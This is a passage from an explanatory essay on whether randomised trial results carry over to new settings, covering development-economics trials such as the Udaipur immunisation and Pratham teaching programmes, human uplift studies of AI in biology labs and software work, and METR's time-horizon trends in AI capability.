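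Their main example comes from Udaipur district in Rajasthan, India. In *Improving Immunisation Coverage in Rural India*, Banerjee, Duflo, Glennerster and Kothari (2010) randomly assigned 134 villages to three groups. One group received a reliable monthly immunisation camp. The second received the same camp, and parents also got a kilogram of lentils for each visit and a set of metal plates when their child completed the course. The third group received neither camps nor incentives.

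| Villages | Children fully immunised | Cost per fully immunised child |
|---|---|---|
| No camp | 6% | |
| Camp | 18% | $56 |
| Camp, lentils and plates | 39% | $28 |

The lentils made the programme cheaper per immunised child because staff cost about the same however many children came. The lentils mainly increased the number of families who finished the course, rather than the number who started it.

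An official elsewhere might divide this programme into the following claims:

| Claim | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|
| Parents do not strongly oppose immunisation | Local: how many children have had at least one vaccine |
| Families can reach a clinic that is open and has vaccines | Local: unannounced visits and stock records |
| Parents put off visits whose benefits come later | General, with a local check on how many children start but don't finish |
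| A small immediate reward overcomes the delay | General: trials of small costs and rewards in preventive health |
| Staff will give the reward to the right families | Local: how well the clinic handles supplies |
| Immunisation prevents disease | General: medical research |

If most local children have had their first vaccine but few have finished the course, the programme looks promising, because parents have already shown that they can reach a clinic and are willing to use it. If few children have had any vaccine, the official has to find out whether parents object to vaccination or the clinics are closed, and lentils may not help in either case.

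Williams notes that Bates and Glennerster describe checking local conditions with simple data, some of it gathered in only two weeks. In one case, a trial in Kenya had found that girls were less likely to become pregnant by older men after learning that these men were more likely to have HIV. In Rwanda, HIV was much less common and many students overestimated how many men had it, so accurate information could have made girls there less cautious. The same assumption, that people respond to information about risk, predicted a benefit in Kenya and possible harm in Rwanda.

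The framework depends on good evidence for the claims about behaviour. Bates and Glennerster assume that people's responses to things like small rewards vary less from place to place than the effects of whole programmes do. This assumption is plausible because a programme can fail at any step, but it still needs testing.

### Where mechanism mapping gives different advice

Williams proposes a similar method called mechanism mapping. An official writes the steps of a programme in one row, from its funding and staff to its final results. A second row lists what must be true for each step to work, and a third lists what is true in her own setting. Any mismatch between the second and third rows shows which part she may need to change.

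Earlier studies can suggest which assumptions to examine most closely. In one review of programmes that gave extra food to poor children, about 64 per cent of the food went to other family members when households took it home, compared with 15 per cent when children ate at a centre. An official planning to send food home should therefore find out how families share it.

The map shows only whether the effect is likely to be larger or smaller than in the original trial. If one mismatch should increase the effect and another should reduce it, the map may not show even that.

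Every change also makes the original trial less relevant, because the official is no longer using the programme it tested. Williams recommends making fewer changes when the evidence is strong, consistent and from similar places, and more when the official knows her own setting well. Research on whether adaptation helps is mixed. A comparison of 307 social programmes in Germany and Sweden found that new and adapted programmes did better than those imported unchanged, but a review of parenting programmes found no average difference between imported and home-grown ones. Williams points out that these averages don't show whether the changes were suitable.

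He considers his method close to Bates and Glennerster's and to Cartwright and Hardie's search for support factors. But the three methods would sometimes lead to different decisions. Suppose an official wants to copy the Udaipur programme but give parents mobile phone credit instead of lentils.

Bates and Glennerster's framework would probably support the change if trials elsewhere showed that small rewards of many kinds work. Williams would treat it as a new programme with new assumptions, including that mothers have phones, and would be more reluctant if the official knew little about the district. Cartwright and Hardie would ask for evidence that phone credit can play the same causal role there. If mothers take children to the clinic but fathers own the phones, the credit may not go to the parent who makes the trip.

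An official could notice the problem with the phones using any of these methods, but they differ on what she should do if she finds no such problem. Bates and Glennerster would let general evidence about behaviour count in the programme's favour, much as Guyatt and colleagues let a trial count unless a doctor finds a compelling reason against it. Cartwright and Hardie would still want a positive reason to believe that people in this district will respond similarly. Their approach is safer when a failed programme would do harm, but it may delay a useful programme that is cheap and easy to stop.

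### From a temporary price cut to a permanent one

Economic theory can sometimes predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. The RAND health insurance experiment, which ran in six American cities from 1974 to 1981, randomly assigned families to plans under which they paid between nothing and 95 per cent of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit. The government wanted to know how the price of care would affect how much care people used under a permanent scheme. But the experiment lasted only three or five years for each family, and people with free care for a limited time have a reason to get treatment before it ends.

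The economist Kenneth Arrow addressed this problem in 1975 in *Two Notes on Inferring Long Run Behavior from Social Experiments*. Deaton and Cartwright explain his solution, which divides time into the period of the trial and the period after it. It uses three quantities:

- *s₁₁* is the change in care during the trial when the price during the trial rises by a dollar.
- *s₁₂* is the change in care during the trial when the price after the trial rises by a dollar.
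- *s₂₁* is the change in care after the trial when the price during the trial rises by a dollar.

The argument has four steps:

1. A permanent price change affects both periods, so its effect on care in the first period is *S = s₁₁ + s₁₂*. This assumes that people know about the later price and take it into account.
2. The trial measures *s₁₁*, because it changes the price only while it lasts. This relies on random assignment.
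3. Nobody in the trial faces a different later price, so it can't measure *s₁₂*. But if investigators keep recording both groups' use of care afterwards, they can measure *s₂₁*. They must continue until the trial has stopped affecting how much care people use.
4. According to consumer theory, *s₁₂ = s₂₁*, a result called Slutsky symmetry. Therefore *S = s₁₁ + s₂₁*, and investigators can measure both terms.

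The last step assumes that people plan consistently across both periods. Let *e* be the least money a family needs to reach a given standard of living at prices *p₁* and *p₂*. If *p₁* rises by a small amount, *e* rises by that amount times the care the family uses in the first period. The family's care in each period is therefore the rate at which *e* changes with that period's price. It follows that *s₁₂* and *s₂₁* are the same second derivative of *e*, taken in a different order:

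*s₁₂ = ∂²e/∂p₂∂p₁ = ∂²e/∂p₁∂p₂ = s₂₁*

These are "compensated" responses, which means that they leave out any change in care that occurs because lower prices make a family better off.

Suppose a trial cuts the price of a doctor's visit by $10 for one year. Families in the treatment group make two more visits than the comparison group that year and 0.8 fewer the next, because they brought some visits forward. By symmetry, a $10 cut in next year's price would reduce this year's visits by 0.8, since families would wait. A permanent cut would therefore add 1.2 visits a year, compared with the two added during the trial's one-year cut.

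For the American trials of a negative income tax, Metcalf (1971), in *Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments*, assumed instead that what people do in one period doesn't change what they want in the next, so the periods are linked only through the family's budget. This assumption is less convincing for medical care, because somebody who has a tooth filled this year doesn't need it filled next year. Arrow's method allows for such links, but it requires records from after the trial.

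Metcalf found that a temporary trial exaggerates people's response to a change in take-home pay per hour but understates their response to extra income. A family can spread a three-year payment over the rest of its life, so the payment affects work less than a permanent one would. With an interest rate of 10 per cent a year and 30 years to plan for, a permanent payment would have about 3.8 times the income effect that a three-year trial measures. This calculation assumes that families can borrow freely, but poor families often can't. They may spend much of a temporary payment at once, in which case multiplying by 3.8 would overstate the effect of a permanent payment.

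Devereux, Balesh Abadi and Omran (*Correcting for Transitory Effects in RCTs*, 2019) looked in the RAND data for the rush to get treatment before coverage ended. They could separate it from other changes because families had been randomly assigned to three or five years of coverage. Families with free care spent about $1,339 per person in ordinary years and $182 more in their last year, in 2011 dollars. In ordinary years, people who had to pay 95 per cent of their bills spent $539 less than those with free care. An analysis that ignored the last-year effect put the difference at $574, about 7 per cent higher.

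The correction is small and somewhat uncertain. Spending rose more in the final year with free care than on the 95 per cent plan, but for total spending this difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for some kinds of spending, such as drugs.

In *Intertemporal Substitution in Health Care Demand*, Lin and Sacks found a larger difference when prices changed for a shorter time. Once people in the RAND experiment reached their yearly limit, care was free for the rest of the year. Lin and Sacks estimated that people were about twice as sensitive to short-lasting price changes as to long-lasting ones. The two results are compatible if people shift more of their care when a low price lasts for months rather than years. Neither directly tests Arrow's symmetry assumption.

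Theory can also connect policies that look different. Deaton and Cartwright describe how Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin analysed Mexico's Progresa programme, which paid parents whose children went to school. Suppose a child could earn 50 pesos by working, and the programme pays 20 pesos for attending school. The family faces the same choice as if it had 20 pesos of extra income and the child's wage were 30. Economists can therefore use data on wages and family incomes to predict the effect of a payment that nobody has tried. The prediction was partly successful. It assumes families treat the two situations as equivalent, and Deaton and Cartwright warn that behavioural economists have found many cases where people don't.

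### Redesigning a programme: teaching at the right level

Many Indian children fall behind early and then sit through lessons they can't follow. The Indian charity Pratham developed an approach, now called teaching at the right level, that groups children by what they can already do and teaches each group basic reading and arithmetic. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) describes a series of randomised trials in which Pratham and economists changed how they delivered it.

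| Place | Who taught | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai and Vadodara, from 2001 | Young women hired to teach the weakest pupils | Average scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations in the second year |
| Jaunpur district, from 2005 | Village volunteers, outside school | Children who attended read better, but most did not attend |
| Bihar, summer 2008 | Government teachers, in a one-month camp | Scores rose |
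| Bihar and Uttarakhand, school year | Government teachers with new training and materials | No clear gain |
| Haryana, 2012–13 | Government teachers, in a separate hour with pupils grouped by level | Hindi scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations, but mathematics did not improve |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2013–14 | Pratham staff and volunteers, in short camps at school | Scores rose by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations |

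The failures occurred at different steps. In Jaunpur, the teaching helped those who came, so the main problem was attendance. In Bihar, government teachers used the method successfully in summer camps, so their lack of success during the school year suggested that they weren't using it then, probably because they felt obliged to cover the official curriculum. In Haryana, the programme set aside an hour for the method and trained officials to supervise it.

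This is good evidence that studying a mechanism can help people repair a programme. Repeating the Mumbai version in Bihar might have shown only that it failed. But knowledge of the mechanism did not replace trials, because each explanation led to a new design that had to be tested in a further trial.

The series also took more than a decade, and Pratham was involved throughout. Pratham's staff led the teaching in the version with the largest gains, so that result doesn't show what a government could achieve alone. Rukmini Banerji, who co-wrote the article, was also Pratham's chief executive. Given the trials, the gains were probably real, but people may be more likely to write about a programme that eventually succeeded than about one that its designers revised several times and then abandoned.

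### When the account of the mechanism is wrong

Researchers can measure an effect correctly and still misunderstand what caused it. One explanation of the Udaipur result is that parents intended to immunise their children but kept putting it off, and a small reward gave them a reason to go now. Another is that the families were poor enough to need the food, a kilogram of lentils worth about three-quarters of a day's wage. If parents were procrastinating, a similar gift might also work in a richer district. If they needed the food, it would probably do less there. The trial compared camps with and without rewards, so it can't show which explanation is right.

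Williams describes a more surprising case, Tools of the Mind, an American programme that aimed to improve young children's self-control, working memory and similar skills. A small trial in New Jersey found strong benefits, but a larger one in other states found negative effects, even though teachers had carried out most of the planned activities. The evaluators thought a full school day had left little time for free play, which children needed to absorb what they had learned. If they were right, free play was a necessary step in the programme, although it had seemed unimportant.

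Even a map drawn after a project's results are known can point to the wrong problem. Williams maps the Bangladesh nutrition project and identifies one failure, mothers' lack of control over food. He marks the hiring and training of workers as adequate, although White's assessment lists poor training among the main causes of the disappointing results. An official who relied on this map might have invited mothers-in-law to the classes but left the village workers unable to read the growth charts.

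Dividing a programme into links can also make a prediction less precise. Suppose an official estimates that 60 to 90 per cent of parents of unimmunised children are willing to immunise them, that 50 to 80 per cent of those parents can reach a working clinic, and that 30 to 60 per cent of the parents who can reach one will respond to a reward. Multiplying these figures gives a prediction that the reward would lead to the immunisation of between 9 and 43 per cent of unimmunised children. The original trial measured the whole effect directly, but only for Udaipur.

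Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, suggest that trial reports include "structured speculation", in which researchers state where they expect the result to hold and where they don't. This is meant to make researchers more careful about predictions based on mechanisms. If they record specific predictions before the next trial, they can't adjust their account of the mechanism to fit its result. Other people can also check whether these predictions are more accurate than assuming that the next effect will equal the average of earlier ones.

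A recorded prediction can still be wrong, and researchers can avoid being proved wrong by making it vague. Williams also objects that researchers who report a trial usually have no particular target setting in mind. An official has one, so before a programme starts she could write down how many parents she expects to visit the clinic, how many children she expects to finish the course, and which link she thinks is most likely to fail.

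## Do trials of people using AI hold when the AI changes?

Someone who wants to act on a trial of an AI system often can't use the system that was tested, because its developer has replaced it since the trial began. The immunisation programme from Udaipur is easier to copy in this respect, because an official can hand out the same lentils.

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Most are randomised trials that compare people who are allowed to use the system with people who are not. The systems are usually large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which answer questions and write text or computer code. Companies and governments use the results to judge whether a model makes workers more productive or would help an untrained person do something dangerous. Despite the name, the effect can be negative, as in one well-known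 trial where AI made people slower.

The result of a trial of people using AI depends on the model, how skilled the participants are at using it, and what the comparison group uses instead, all of which can change within months.

### How uplift can fall while the model improves

Suppose researchers ask people to find errors in a complicated set of accounts. One group can use a language model, while the comparison group has only a search engine. A year later, the researchers repeat the trial with a better model, but by then the search engine also gives AI-generated answers.

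| | Success in the comparison group | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Second year | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

People with the model do better in the second year than in the first, but the uplift has halved because the comparison group has improved more. If people with the old search engine would still succeed 20 per cent of the time, the new model's uplift over it is 35 points.

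Which figure matters depends on the decision. A company about to release the model may want the 10-point figure, which measures what the model adds to the tools people already have. A government that wants to know how many more people can now do a dangerous task needs the 35-point figure.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run human uplift studies or were running one. One of them warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the comparison shifts so gradually that nobody notices how much has changed. For example, suppose five models appear in turn and each raises the success rate by 8 points over the last. Five studies that each compare a new model with the previous one will each find an effect of only 8 points, although the success rate will have risen by 40 points in total.

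Users change too. Another interviewee said that someone who has never used a language model might gain little from one today but much more after six months of practice. A third complained that people don't distinguish how well users do with a model now from how well they would do a few years after its release. A trial measures how well they do now, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs to know how well they would do later.

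### Which problems are specific to language models?

Paskov and colleagues, led by researchers at the American research institute RAND, grouped the problems from the interviews into nine kinds. They then judged how much each kind is due to the nature of language models.

| Judgement | Problems |
|---|---|
| Familiar from other trials, and the usual remedies largely work | Choosing realistic tasks; recruiting the right people; reporting studies that involve secrets; interpreting results across models and over time |
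| Familiar, but the usual remedies are inadequate | Choosing what the comparison group may use; differences in skill with AI; people sharing or secretly using AI; people's expectations of AI |
| Specific to language models | The model changing during the study |

A developer can change a model, or the filters and tools around it, without telling anyone. One interviewee had planned a study around models that could run code, then found that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If such a change reaches everyone in the treatment group at once, the comparison between the groups can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system rather than of a particular model.

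The main remedy interviewees proposed is a versioned snapshot, a fixed copy of the model that the developer labels and keeps available throughout the study. A snapshot lets researchers identify which model they tested, but it doesn't ensure that the result applies to the next one. Snapshots would be more useful if they stayed available after a new model came out. Researchers could then randomly assign new participants to the old model, the new model or neither, which would separate improvements in the model from improvements in people's skill at using it.

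It is surprising that Paskov and colleagues place interpreting results across models and time among the problems for which the usual remedies largely work. The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial, and one of their own interviewees pointed out that this means recruiting a new group of people each time. A trial of any treatment can go out of date, but a trial of AI may do so before its investigators have written it up, which seldom happens with a drug trial.

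The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Three of the tasks formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

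Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had arranged for these models to run without the safety filters that detect dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

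The treatment changed even during the eight-week trial. The AI group gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

In the AI group, 4 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Applied to the internet group's rate of 6.6 per cent, the interval means AI could have reduced the completion rate to under 2 per cent or raised it to about 17 per cent.

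The trial provided little information on this point because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had designed it assuming that 18.8 per cent would finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result rules out the rise of 22 percentage points they had planned for, but not a doubling of a very low rate.

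The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In a cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which updates a range of plausible effects using the data. The model lets the effect vary between tasks, as Meager's microcredit model let it vary between countries. They estimated that, on a typical new task of this kind, people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it. The 95 per cent credible interval, which contains the true ratio with 95 per cent probability according to the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an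 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

This estimate is more informative than the primary result, but Hong and colleagues devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks are a small sample for predicting results on a sixth.

### What a null result says about the next model

Hong and colleagues write that the upper end of their interval probably rules out an effect larger than 2.62-fold. That limit applies to a new task only if people use the same models. Everyone in the treatment group used models from mid-2025, so the data don't show how the effect changes as models improve. Similarly, a trial of a training course in one city can't show how the course's effect depends on unemployment. The researchers say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

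A clearly positive result would have been a better guide to newer models. If models from 2025 had doubled the success rate, we could reasonably expect better models to raise it at least as much, unless their developers had made them refuse more requests or the comparison group had acquired better tools. A null result sets no minimum above zero. It also covers only one route to the outcome, and one researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that finding no uplift along one route doesn't rule it out along others.

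Language models had been beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge, and some people had taken this as a sign that they could make novices competent in a laboratory. The trial counts against that inference, because any benefit to novices in mid-2025 was smaller than specialists and experienced forecasters had expected. They had predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Anyone who predicts a large effect from a newer model's test scores therefore needs to explain why those scores should now be a better guide.

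*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines, one of which tells researchers to state when people should not extrapolate from their findings. It also offers a template for stating a result. Filled in for the biology trial, it would read roughly as follows:

- People and task: novices near Boston attempting three core laboratory tasks.
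- Treatment: access to leading models of mid-2025, as well as the internet.
- Estimated change: 1.4 percentage points fewer people finishing, with a ratio between 0.24 and 2.62.
- Comparison: the internet without AI.
- Period: eight weeks in the summer of 2025.
- Scope: any claim about other people, tasks or models needs further evidence.

This would prevent a newspaper from reporting that "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory". But it would be less useful to someone who has to decide about a newer model this month, because she would learn only that she needs more evidence. The "structured speculation" that Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg recommend for trials in general would help her more, because the researchers would also have to say what they expect to happen when the model improves.

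Some of the guidelines also make trials slower. They recommend a *p*-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same effect, researchers would need about 70 per cent more participants. The stricter threshold is a sensible protection against false alarms, but a larger trial takes longer to organise and may test a model that fewer people still use. The guidelines are untested, as the paper acknowledges.

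### Software developers in 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied people at the other end of the skill range. The researchers, who work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large public software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a fault, and the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average.

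The programmers mostly used Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed. They could also use search engines on every task, and some search engines use AI, so the comparison was less strict than in the biology trial.

| | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
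| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| AI researchers' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured result has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent more time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects so well that it could add little. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up from years on a project.

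These explanations are tentative, because 16 people are too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups. If they are right, the result should not apply to beginners or to small new projects. Becker and colleagues make this point and add that better models might speed up the same programmers on the same projects.

### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether this had happened. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using AI agents, which can carry out a long series of steps without help. METR (2026) reported these results:

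| | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The interval for the returning programmers only slightly overlaps the one from the first trial, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. But METR calls the new data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the trial. The two results therefore don't establish that newer tools turned a slowdown into a speedup within a year.

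Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it would save 5 of the 20 hours, or 25 per cent. If the programmer withholds from a trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, AI saves only 1 of the remaining 12 hours, or about 8 per cent. The trial could measure that saving perfectly and still understate how much AI helps with the programmer's work as a whole.

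Tasks that go missing after random assignment can bias the comparison. One programmer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. People who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

METR thinks its estimates are probably lower limits on the true speedup, but says its data are only very weak evidence about the size of the change since early 2025. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an informal reanalysis posted on a forum, gives an idea of how large the problem could be. It filled in the missing tasks and programmers with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and the estimated speedup rose from METR's overall figure of about 6 per cent to about 20 per cent.

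So even this repeated trial does not isolate the effect of better models, because between the two rounds the programmers also became more used to the tools, the pay fell and the missing tasks changed. As the tools improve further, it will become harder to find people willing to work without them.

### Which findings may outlast the model?

Some of the problems in these trials came from faults in the models. In the biology trial, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. People in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner than people in the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A better model could change this result even if the participants were the same.

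In an early version of the study reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), volunteers used a model that could take in sound and video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to another model, OpenAI's o1. But some volunteers said o1's answers were so long and detailed that they slowed the work down, so the newer model was not better for users in every way.

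That study was too small to measure uplift. With two attempts, four of the five people who used AI completed the task, compared with three of the five who didn't. Experts helped anyone who got stuck.

Other difficulties seem to come from the work itself. Both groups in the biology trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn manual technique better from a demonstration than from written advice. If so, manual skill is a support factor that a better language model doesn't supply.

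Suppose a beginner has to choose the right materials and then carry out a delicate procedure, and success at one is unrelated to success at the other.

| | Choose the right materials | Carry out the procedure | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Older model | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Newer model | 90% | 20% | 18% |

A trial of 150 people would almost certainly miss the difference between success rates of 6 and 8 per cent, yet the newer model triples the success rate. A null result for the older model therefore does not rule out a large effect from the newer one. But while only 20 per cent of people can carry out the procedure, choosing better materials cannot raise overall success above 20 per cent.

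Researchers could estimate such a ceiling by adopting Romero-Severson and colleagues' suggestion to let people attempt each stage of a task even if they failed the one before. When a new model came out, researchers might then need to retest only the stages where its advice could make a difference, though they would have to check that it had not changed the other stages too. The ceiling could also rise. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality might convey practical skills better than text does, and they note that their results may not apply to language models combined with tools that automate laboratory work.

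It is harder to say whether people will keep failing to make good use of AI. In the biology trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture, although this might have helped it to diagnose a problem. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Both problems also depend on the model, because one that prompted users for a photograph, or made fewer mistakes, would require less of a novice.

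The programmers' poor judgement of their own speed may last longer than the slowdown. After the first trial, they believed that AI had reduced the time they took by 20 per cent, when it had increased it by 19 per cent. If AI now saves the returning programmers 18 per cent, the same belief would be almost correct, even if their judgement had not improved. METR still treats programmers' reports of their own speedups as unreliable. The lesson that researchers should measure performance rather than ask about it is more likely to hold for the next model than the 19 per cent figure.

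These are predictions about which causes will persist, and they need testing with new models. Repeating a full trial for every release would be slow and expensive. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues suggested using staged rollouts, since companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once. If the order in which users get access is unrelated to their ability or motivation, researchers can compare those who already have the new model with those still waiting. This could work well for measuring productivity, but it is much less suitable for dangerous uses, where a company needs to know the effect before it releases the model to anyone.

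## Do tests of today's models predict what later models can do?

A capability test measures which tasks a model can complete with specified tools, prompts and computing budget. It is quicker to repeat than a trial because it needs no human participants, and evaluators can often finish one within a few weeks. Companies and governments also use these tests to plan for models that don't exist yet, for example when deciding how soon to strengthen their defences against automated hacking.

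People who plan this way use a model's test results to predict what it will do in real work, and they use the results of today's models to predict what later models will do. Either prediction can be wrong even when the other is right.

Predicting what later models will do from tests of today's models is difficult because the two groups lack overlap. No current model has all the abilities of a later one, so researchers can't make the prediction by reweighting current results. They have to extend a trend or rely on a theory of what produces the abilities.

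### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with software developers. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluators measure it:

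1. They pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks they have to estimate the time.
2. They run the model six times on each task.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is a logistic one, which amounts to this equation:

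*odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)ᵇ*

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 1, its odds are 4 to 1 (an 80 per cent chance of success) on a 30-minute task and 1 to 4 (20 per cent) on an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

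METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a trend line along which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. METR (2026) reported doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extends each trend from that point.

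| Models used | Doubling time | Predicted horizon, September 2026 | Predicted horizon, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours | 1,610 hours |

The highest prediction is about three and a half times the lowest after ten months, and 23 times the lowest after two years.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The fastest of the three trends came closest to this result. The comparison is rough because METR had by then changed its tasks and corrected a mistake in its earlier calculations. In January 2026 it would have been hard to know which trend to trust, since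 the fastest relied on the fewest models.

One forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. The post argued that developers were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

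The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But growth that later levels off can look like steady doubling in its early years, so a good fit to past models can't show when the growth will slow.

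### Why the tasks ran out

To locate a model's horizon, evaluators need tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

By early 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR could not set a useful upper limit because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

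Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 70 per cent of them. Its horizon must be longer than any task tested, and the estimate depends on the steepness of the curve, *b*. The horizon is 37 hours if *b* is 1 and 87 hours if *b* is 0.5.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version of METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks solve the problem only until models can complete those too, and each new set takes more work to prepare, since somebody has to spend a week or more on a task to find out how long it takes.

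### Test tasks and real work

The tasks that models reliably complete inside AI companies are far shorter than a working week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finished real research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's kind of curve to these figures, the 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work was roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week. But the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the trend on METR's tasks. These numbers are only a guide, because we have just two groups of tasks to fit the curve to. They suggest that a test can badly overstate how much a model will do in real work and still be a fair guide to how fast its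 performance is improving.

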